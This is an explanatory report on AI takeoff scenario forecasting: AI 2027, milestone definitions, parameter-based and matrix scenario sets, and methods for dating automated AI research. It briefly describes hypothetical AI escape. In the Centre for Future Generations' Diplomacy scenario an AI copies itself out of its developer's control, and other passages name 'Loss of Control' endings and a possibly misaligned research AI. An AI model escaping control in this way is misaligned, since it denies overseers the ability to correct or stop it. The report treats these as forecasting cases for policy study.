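# Scenario forecasts of AI takeoff speed and the role of great-power competition

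## What a scenario forecast of AI takeoff is

A scenario forecast of AI takeoff is a dated, step-by-step account of how AI systems might take over the research that produces better AI, and what would follow. Earlier events cause later ones, as when a company releases a model one year and a government reacts the next. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

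### AI that does AI research

AI companies improve their systems by using more computing power ("compute") and by finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. Until recently, people did nearly all the research needed to find better algorithms, which involves thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If an AI can do part of this work, the next AI arrives sooner and can do a larger part, and forecasts of AI takeoff are based on this feedback loop.

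AI Futures Project expresses the effect as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish. It applies only to algorithmic progress, which AI Futures Project says is about half of current AI progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by roughly a quarter.

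The loop already runs in a weak form. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, according to *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, an online tracker.

A feedback loop need not keep accelerating, though. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need compute, which faster coding doesn't supply. AI Futures Project gives the example of a field that would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years of ordinary research. With a multiplier of 100, it would hit the same limits in about 18 to 36 days, and progress would then level off. Forecasters' main disagreements include how far AI will get before that happens.

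### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. People often confuse timelines with takeoff speed.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will automate AI research on 1 January 2030, and that its abilities will first double in six months. One thinks each doubling will take 0.7 times as long as the one before, because better AIs do better research. The other thinks each will take 1.2 times as long, because new ideas get harder to find. The first forecaster expects five doublings by May 2031, and the second expects them by September 2033. They agree on when AI research will be automated, but a government would have over two more years to react if the second is right.

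AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates both when takeoff starts and how fast it is, and in its results an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the organisation, was not sure that this is right. If automation comes late, a lot of compute will have accumulated by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast. Because the question is open, a forecaster has to estimate the date and the speed separately.

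### The milestones

Many people forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything. Definitions differ so much that the AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term with a sequence of narrower milestones, four of which matter here.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's compute and no human coders, it matches what human coders would achieve without AI |
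| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | It can fully automate AI research, so that a company would prefer it to the best human research team working without AI | It passes the AC test and, with 1% of the compute, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
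| Superintelligence | It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In those same jobs, it is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

A SAR differs from an AC in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. A company with an AC can build any experiment quickly but still depends on people to decide which ones are worth the compute. Once it has a SAR, it no longer needs them, and the speed of research depends on how good the AIs are and how much compute they have.

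AI Futures Project usually measures takeoff from AC to superintelligence. Its older documents start from a "superhuman coder" instead, which is a stricter standard, so dates for the two milestones are not interchangeable. A superhuman coder must match what a company could do with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its current best and working 30 times as fast.

The lower milestones are also easier to verify than the upper ones. A company could more or less observe that it no longer needs its programmers, but the tests for TED-AI and superintelligence require imagining a future system placed in today's economy. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

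### Why the United States and China

In nearly all these scenarios the leading company is American and its main foreign rival is Chinese. In *AI 2027* they are the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent trails by about six months, and China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. The organisation's revision of August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), found both numbers still about right. It put the real gap at about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks, but said the index arguably understates the gap.

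The choice reflects a difference in government control. Washington can order American companies to slow down, but to slow a Chinese company it can only threaten, sabotage or bargain. Beijing is in the same position with American companies. Closeness alone does not explain the choice, since AI Futures Project places OpenBrain's other competitors three to nine months behind, about as near as DeepCent.

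Takeoff makes a lead in AI more important because each month brings more progress. If research runs at ten times its normal speed, a four-month lead equals more than three years of progress at the usual pace. This gives the leader a reason to press on and the follower a reason to steal, attack or negotiate before the gap grows. The AI Futures Project concludes that the race ends in war, a deal or the "effective surrender" of the weaker side.

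This is an argument about incentives, and governments do not always act on them. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The August revision found no sign that this had happened.

### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

An ordinary prediction attaches a probability to one event by one date, such as a 60% chance of an AC by the end of 2030. A scenario strings many events together, and every added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Kokotajlo accepts this. In an interview with Clara Collier (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026), he called scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasting, useful because writing out each step can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than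 it seemed.

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. To get the overall probability, a reader has to account for the chance that governments do slow it down. Suppose the chance of an AC by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. News of a treaty could sharply reduce the 45% without changing the 60%.

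*AI 2027* is a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is primarily a recommendation, meaning that it describes what people ought to do. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also contains a conditional forecast. Its authors do not expect governments to carry out the plan, but they predict that the consequences they describe would follow if governments did.

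### The most likely year and the median

The "2027" in *AI 2027* has caused a good deal of confusion, most of it statistical. Take an invented forecast for the arrival of some milestone:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| 2031–2040 | 27% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

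The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027, although the forecaster gives the milestone only a 20% chance of arriving that year. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, which falls in 2030. Other percentiles work the same way. The 10th percentile is the date by which that chance reaches 10%, about the middle of 2027, and the 90th falls after 2040.

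Statisticians call this shape right-skewed because it has a long tail towards later dates. AI forecasts tend to have this shape because the milestone cannot arrive before today, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. AI Futures Project also expects growth in compute and research staff to slow over time. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 for an AC, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

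When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. (Counted by date of arrival, as in the table, that is the 20th percentile.) The authors later pushed their forecast back, but several newspapers overstated the change by comparing the old mode with the new medians, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

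### Where the practice comes from

Scenario writing began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. His scenarios were sequences of events leading from the present into the future. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn recommends them for finding "the branching points dependent upon critical choices" and to counter the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present. A branch point in an AI scenario is likewise a decision or event after which the story divides.

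The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous and also changed it. Its planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise led by Kahn in 1967, and Shell was writing its own scenarios by the early 1970s. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) presents the company's argument that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, and so fail just when the world changes in a major way. But Wack and Ian Wilson of General Electric also dropped Kahn's sequence of events. According to Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenerios*, they used "scenario" to mean one of several alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its scenarios, while Wack's assigned none.

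Shell's reputation for scenario planning rests largely on Wack's claim that its 1972 scenarios let the company foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the scenario archives, treats that story as partly myth. It finds that Shell also used scenarios to persuade its own managers and Western governments of its preferred picture of the oil market. A vivid scenario by people with a policy to promote may also be meant to persuade.

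AI scenario writers returned to Kahn's sequence of events and added the dates and probabilities that Shell had left out. Kokotajlo set the pattern with *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he posted more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote a history of 2022, then continued year by year to 2026, taking each year as given when he wrote the next and not fixing the ending in advance. He foresaw a struggle between the United States and China over chips, though he expected it in 2024 and American export controls came in 2022. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda, but later said it mostly hadn't happened. OpenAI hired him about a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

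## Choosing the form of the scenario

Forecasters of AI takeoff have to decide how many futures to describe, and in how much detail. A single long story can show how one event leads to the next, but it follows only one path. A grid of short descriptions can cover every possibility, but it shows little about how any of them would come about. Forecasters have tried both, and several forms in between.

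### One detailed storyline

The method behind *AI 2027* goes back to a workshop in June 2021. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked participants to write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible steps in each other's, then revise and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" His own entry became *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote it forwards from the present because, he explained, most authors choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold. He admitted that he invented a lot to get enough detail, and that he sometimes kept a step he found implausible because he could think of nothing better.

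*AI 2027* took far more work than the 2021 piece. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the earlier piece had taken him roughly two months at half time, while *AI 2027* had taken five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first and continued one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

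The AI Futures Project mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores for 2025 and 2026. In its scenario, AI speeds up AI research from 2027, so those trends are no longer a good guide. It thought the events described for that year might plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster.

When the writers reached 2027, they occasionally paused to play war games. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the game, which takes 8 to 14 people about four hours. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Each player takes a role, such as a government or a company, and pursues its aims. The organisation starts there because it considers this the last point at which its forecast is close to robust. After that, governments would consider extreme moves.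 Cyberattacks have occurred in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few.

About 25 of these games informed the scenario. In one, players had their advanced AIs build reliable lie detectors for use on people. This made a treaty between the United States and China much easier, because each side could question the other's leaders every day about cheating. The president also used the detectors to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team hadn't been thinking about this before. The example is a good argument for the form, since nobody would have found the idea by listing important factors. It is weaker evidence of how likely such events are. The players have included AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, so the games are better evidence of what such people expect Beijing to do than of what Beijing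 would do.

Politics remained the weakest part of the scenario even after more than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft. The team asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, but nobody knew, so it went with a best guess, Vice President Vance. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, became law, but the actual bill then failed. Such guesses matter a good deal because the scenario's outcome depends on what governments do.

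The team first wrote the ending in which the race continues. It later added the "slowdown" ending, from roughly the same premises, because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Kokotajlo had warned in 2021 against choosing an ending and then finding a way to it, and the slowdown ending comes close to that. It went through several drafts and may well be plausible, but it has a weaker claim to be a forecast than the race ending.

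### Why detail persuades

The details that make a scenario less probable often make it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this the conjunction fallacy. The rule that people break is simple. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A alone, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

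People often judge an event's probability by cues such as how typical it seems or how easily they can picture it, and a specific case can be easier to picture than the broad category it belongs to. For example, a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and China in 2028 is at least as likely as a blockade of Taiwan followed by such a break, since the blockade is only one way the break could happen. The longer version can still seem more believable because it gives a reason for the break.

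Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI automates coding, Chinese spies steal the model, the US government finds out, talks between the two governments fail, and the leading American company continues its research. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of happening.

That doesn't make its conclusion unlikely, because the company might press on even if nobody stole anything. Suppose it would do so in half of the futures in which at least one of the first four steps fails. Those futures have a 59% probability, so they add about 30 percentage points, bringing the overall chance that the company presses on to 62%. A critic who multiplies out the steps shows that the exact story is improbable, but to reject the conclusion, the critic must also show that other routes to it are unlikely.

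Kokotajlo responded to the objection by telling Sun that the probability of this exact scenario is "extremely small", but that he expects broad similarities between the story and what happens. He wants more scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures instead of one path. A contest for alternative scenarios had drawn only about 15 entries by the time of the interview, and he thought most of them were poor.

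AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) concedes that an author who has written out a future in detail may come to overrate its likelihood, because it is now easier to imagine than the futures nobody has written. The paper also admits that readers can't tell which steps the author is confident about, since saying that something happens with 38% probability would awkwardly interrupt the story. Footnotes can state the author's confidence, and outside reviewers can find the gaps. The paper maintains that writing a scenario still clears up more confusion than arguing in the abstract, but doesn't measure this.

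### A set built from parameters

A forecaster can avoid depending on one path by listing what might vary, then writing a scenario for each important combination. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did this between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 candidate parameters (its published tables list 22) and applied two tests to them.

The first criterion was decision relevance, meaning that a change in the parameter would alter major choices about policy, investment or research. The second was causal independence, meaning that no parameter should be a remote cause or a mere consequence of the others, so that each would add something different. The Centre therefore dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan, which would matter mainly through its effects on chip supply and the arms race. It also dropped job losses because they depend largely on how capable AI becomes.

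Nine parameters remained. Four concern the technology: economically useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, and a method of alignment (making an AI share its developer's goals) that still works when people can no longer judge the AI's output. The other five concern competition and control: a clear front-runner among developers, powerful models that anyone can download, a narrow American lead over China, an escalating rivalry between the two governments, and a binding international safety agreement. Each has a yes-or-no threshold. For example, the American lead counts as narrow if it is under a year, and AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast.

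One parameter the Centre rejected was an abrupt takeoff, in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre judged that its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. Leaving it out may be reasonable in a general guide for policymakers, but someone forecasting takeoff speed would have to include it.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre reduced them by morphological analysis, which means listing every combination and striking out those that don't make sense. A single judgement that two values can't occur together removes 128 combinations. The Centre ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead unless there was an international agreement, reasoning that a company a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China. This holds only if the company is American, so the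 rule also removes worlds in which a Chinese company leads by a year.

The Centre also removed combinations that it found plausible but less useful, such as futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explained that misuse matters more for policy. It then grouped the rest into about ten storylines and sent drafts to 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The drafters had assumed that an arms race would end in war, but some experts thought a long armed standoff was more likely, so the final set includes both.

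Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell the five resulting scenarios period by period, each with two endings.

| Scenario | What drives it | The United States and China | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data run short and progress slows | The arms race fades because neither side expects a decisive military edge | *A Bright Winter*; *Decentralised Mayhem* |
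| Big AI | A few American companies come to dominate | Export controls keep China behind | *The Agent Economy*; *Silicon Blackmail* |
| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself out of its developer's control in late 2027 | Both governments restrict the release of stronger models | *Licensed Utopia*; *Unstable Pause* |
| Arms Race | Both governments start secret AI projects | China steals American models, and a crisis follows over Taiwan | *Hot War*; *Multipolar World* |
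| Take-off | AI automates its own development | Each government backs its leading company | *The Cognitive Revolution*; *Loss of Control* |

A set of scenarios like Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers much more ground than *AI 2027*, including a future in which takeoff never comes. It also records what its authors excluded, so readers can dispute those choices. The Centre considered adding probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility. It chose the scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought. The fact that two of the ten endings belong to the Arms Race therefore doesn't mean that an arms race has a 20% chance.

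In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's GO-Science combines six critical uncertainties into five scenarios and expects the real future to contain elements of several. Because the scenarios overlap, forecasters can't assign them probabilities that add up to 100%.

Agreement between the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* is not independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, the Centre drew on *What 2026 looks like*, and Daan Juijn, one of the Centre's authors, reviewed *AI 2027* before publication. The two projects also share plot details. In both, China's leaders consider waiting for a better American model before they steal one, because they expect to get only one chance.

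### A matrix of worlds

A forecaster who asks fewer questions can keep every combination of answers. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) uses three questions with two possible answers each and keeps all eight resulting worlds. It was written by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who previously built AI systems in the US government.

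The first is whether AI reaches superintelligence, which they take to include the ability to improve itself, or stays "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress levels off for a long time and remains uneven across tasks. The second is whether a country that has fallen behind can easily catch up. This is easy if rivals can steal models or train their own to imitate the best ones, but hard if the lead depends on chips, data and expertise that are difficult to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or concentrating on using and copying what others build.

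| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the top |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads to many actors |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation |
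| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Competition much like that over 5G |

Worlds One and Two differ only in what China does. In World One, whoever reaches superintelligence first could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, secrecy and perhaps emergency powers over industry, and it would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. Both governments would have reason to fear losing control of the technology, so they might agree to hold back. Such a deal would be fragile because each side could gain by breaking it and would struggle to check whether the other was complying.

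In World Two, the same technology arrives, but the United States has no close rival. It still has to protect its models and chips, but it probably doesn't need a crash programme and can slow down so that safety work can keep pace. Its main difficulty is persuading other countries to trust it with so much power. China's choice therefore determines whether slowing down requires a treaty or only an American decision.

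The matrix is useful in an argument. Two people who disagree about export controls can place themselves on it and may find that they agree about policy but expect different futures. The eight worlds also cover every possibility without overlapping, so a forecaster can give them probabilities that add up to 100%. Each world rests on only three claims, so the conjunction fallacy distorts these probabilities less than it would for a long story.

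The drawback is that the axes leave out almost everything about takeoff, including its dates and speed. A three-month takeoff and a ten-year one both belong in World One, as long as catching up is hard and China is racing.

A two-way split also leaves out intermediate cases. China might invest moderately, or catching up might be only fairly hard. Sullivan and Feldman accept this but reply that policymakers can put probabilities on each axis. Partial Chinese investment, for example, raises the odds that Beijing stays close behind or unexpectedly catches up. This is a fair answer if someone writes the probabilities down, but Sullivan and Feldman leave that to the reader.

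Intermediate values seem to matter more on some scenario axes than on others. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports a survey of foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Respondents answered two questions about 2035 on scales from 0 to 100. One asked whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI. Respondents split into two camps, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so a yes-or-no axis would lose little information on this question.

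The same experts gave an average score of 32 when asked how far countries would share common rules for AI, with many answers close to 30. Splitting that scale into two categories would turn an expectation of weak rules into an expectation of none. The survey had 362 respondents, 84% of them based in North America. It measured opinion, so even where experts split into two camps, the actual outcome could lie between them.

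The axes also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it expects catching up to be, and that American export controls can make catching up harder. They also expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China would start racing almost at once. World Two would then turn into something like World One. They defend the matrix on the grounds that it at least forces policymakers to state their assumptions and plan for more than one future.

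Dependence between the answers can change a world's probability a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the two answers to each of the three questions are equally likely. If the questions are independent, every world has a probability of 12.5%. Now suppose that China races in 80% of futures that lead to superintelligence and in 20% of the others. The overall chance that China races is still 50%, but the probability of World One rises to 20% and that of World Two falls to 5%.

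The Centre for Future Generations dealt with dependence between variables by deleting combinations it considered unrealistic, which risks removing plausible ones. It deleted an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains from automation. Sullivan and Feldman keep two similar worlds, Five and Seven. The United States imposed chip controls in 2022, well before AI could automate research, which is some reason to side with Sullivan and Feldman.

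It is safer to ask first how likely superintelligence is, and then how likely China is to race in each case. This turns the matrix into a tree, and each path through it can serve as the outline of a dated story. The Centre's scenarios already work partly like this, since some share the same opening text until an event makes them diverge.

### A story that tests a policy

A scenario can also be used to test a plan, a method AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at every step what would happen next. If they can't, the policy has a serious problem, but succeeding shows only that it meets a minimum standard. Ordinary scenario planning, by contrast, explores many futures to prepare for each.

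The writer should also keep asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others have done. For instance, countries that sign an AI treaty would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways out of it. A writer who has them comply needs to explain why.

The common proposal that the United States should beat China to AGI doesn't specify what Washington would do with its lead. The writer Gwern, whom AI Futures Project quotes, imagines that America wins and China begins a crash programme that will catch up in a year. During that year, Washington could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell Beijing the technology or do nothing, and these choices lead to very different worlds.

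AI Futures Project can't see how legal liability for AI companies would change the choice OpenBrain faces in *AI 2027*. At one point in the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that makes its research 50 times as fast but may be misaligned, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it gives up the lead if it stops. AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which liability might help a great deal. The disagreement would then be about which scenario is more plausible, which is a clearer question.

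The AI Futures Project also found a fault in its plan while writing *Plan A*, the scenario in *AI 2040*. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. It therefore added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its advice about what to do now.

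The equilibrium question works less well when leaders ignore their countries' interests. A reader commenting on the proposal cited Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and argued that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could shift American policy without any change in incentives. AI Futures Project had partly anticipated this objection. It grants that actors may fail to pursue their interests out of ignorance or poor coordination, but wants the scenario's author to state the reason. This is a sensible rule for writing scenarios, but it does not help predict when a leader will act on impulse, and a takeoff scenario may depend on a handful of such decisions.

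Authors can also make a weak policy look effective by choosing convenient circumstances. For policies that would help only marginally, AI Futures Project suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the author had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it. It argues that few people test their favourite proposals this way because doing so would expose the weak points, and that testing a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little gain. In *AI 2040*, the same people designed the plan and wrote the story in which it succeeds, so having critics write the story would be a harder test.

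## Dating the automation of AI research

To date a milestone, forecasters usually choose a quantity they can measure today, which they call an anchor. They estimate how fast it is growing and guess what level it will have reached when the milestone arrives. For the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, AI Futures Project has used as anchors the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

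Earlier forecasters mostly based their estimates on the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing speed and predicted AGI in 2010, later revising the date to 2040. Others have surveyed experts, but AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI. That 69-year gap is a good reason to base forecasts on something measurable.

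To become a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI must also acquire research taste. In the AI Futures Model, the time between AC and SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. Forecasters had little data on taste until recently. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, cited preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers.

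### Time horizon

METR tests AI systems on software tasks that it has also timed people doing. An AI with an 80% time horizon of four hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer four hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam says that Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of about four hours in early 2026, up from a few seconds for the best AI of early 2020.

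METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. After it added longer tasks in January 2026 and removed some flawed ones, the recent trend looked more like a doubling every three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share can't grow as fast once it is large.

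To get a date, the forecaster has to decide what time horizon an AC would have. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated one year at 80% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times Mythos Preview's four hours, so the time horizon would have to double about nine more times. That would take three years at his estimate of four months per doubling, giving early 2029, or over five years at the old rate of seven months, giving mid-2031. His median was earlier than both dates because his model lets the doublings speed up.

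The trend in time horizons may need to speed up in forecasts, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the curve must at some point bend upwards towards infinity, but nobody knows how soon. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, complains in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that one parameter for this effect could move the AC in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. The model's forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

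The measurements have also become less reliable. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. The top of that range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

Test tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's *Notes* summarises a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark.

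### Coding uplift

By August 2026 AI Futures Project preferred to anchor on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. At an uplift of 1, AI contributes nothing. The simplest version of the method therefore subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

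Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. The part AI adds must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one number at a time shows which of his guesses matter:

| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
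| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The full AI Futures Model implies a threshold of 32 for an AC in the median case. Using 32 instead of 20 delays the AC by less than four months, so uncertainty about the exact threshold doesn't matter much. This is the method's big advantage over extrapolating time horizon. Its main weakness is that the forecast is sensitive to the estimate of present uplift. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest believable figure, adds almost two years.

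That figure comes from a controlled trial by METR, in which software developers submitted tasks and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR estimated uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, but the trial's design had stopped working by the time METR (2026) published its February update. Some developers avoided the tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the AI ran. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a bad guide to the real effect.

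Survey estimates are much higher. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 1.25x in one survey and 4x in another seven months later. The part AI adds would then have grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time is still right even though the level is wrong. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

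People outside Anthropic reported slower growth. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had raised the value of their work. The typical answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain above 1 doubled about every seven months over the first year, but the respondents' forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months over the second. The comparison is loose because value differs from coding speed, for which the same people reported a median speed-up of 3 times. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

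A company's code output is less subjective, but it doesn't translate directly into uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, a figure the company said almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR note (2026), Kwa tried to convert this figure into uplift. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in the standard way economists call Cobb–Douglas, uplift for the whole job is 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI writes longer programs to do the same job.

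### Revenue

In December 2025, leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue, which was growing about 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. AI Futures Project acknowledged there was "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

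The August version relates revenue to AI capability rather than to time, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses the leading company's revenue when it has just built an AC, then uses these trends to convert that revenue into an index score and the score into a date. A guess ten times too high makes the date about a year too late.

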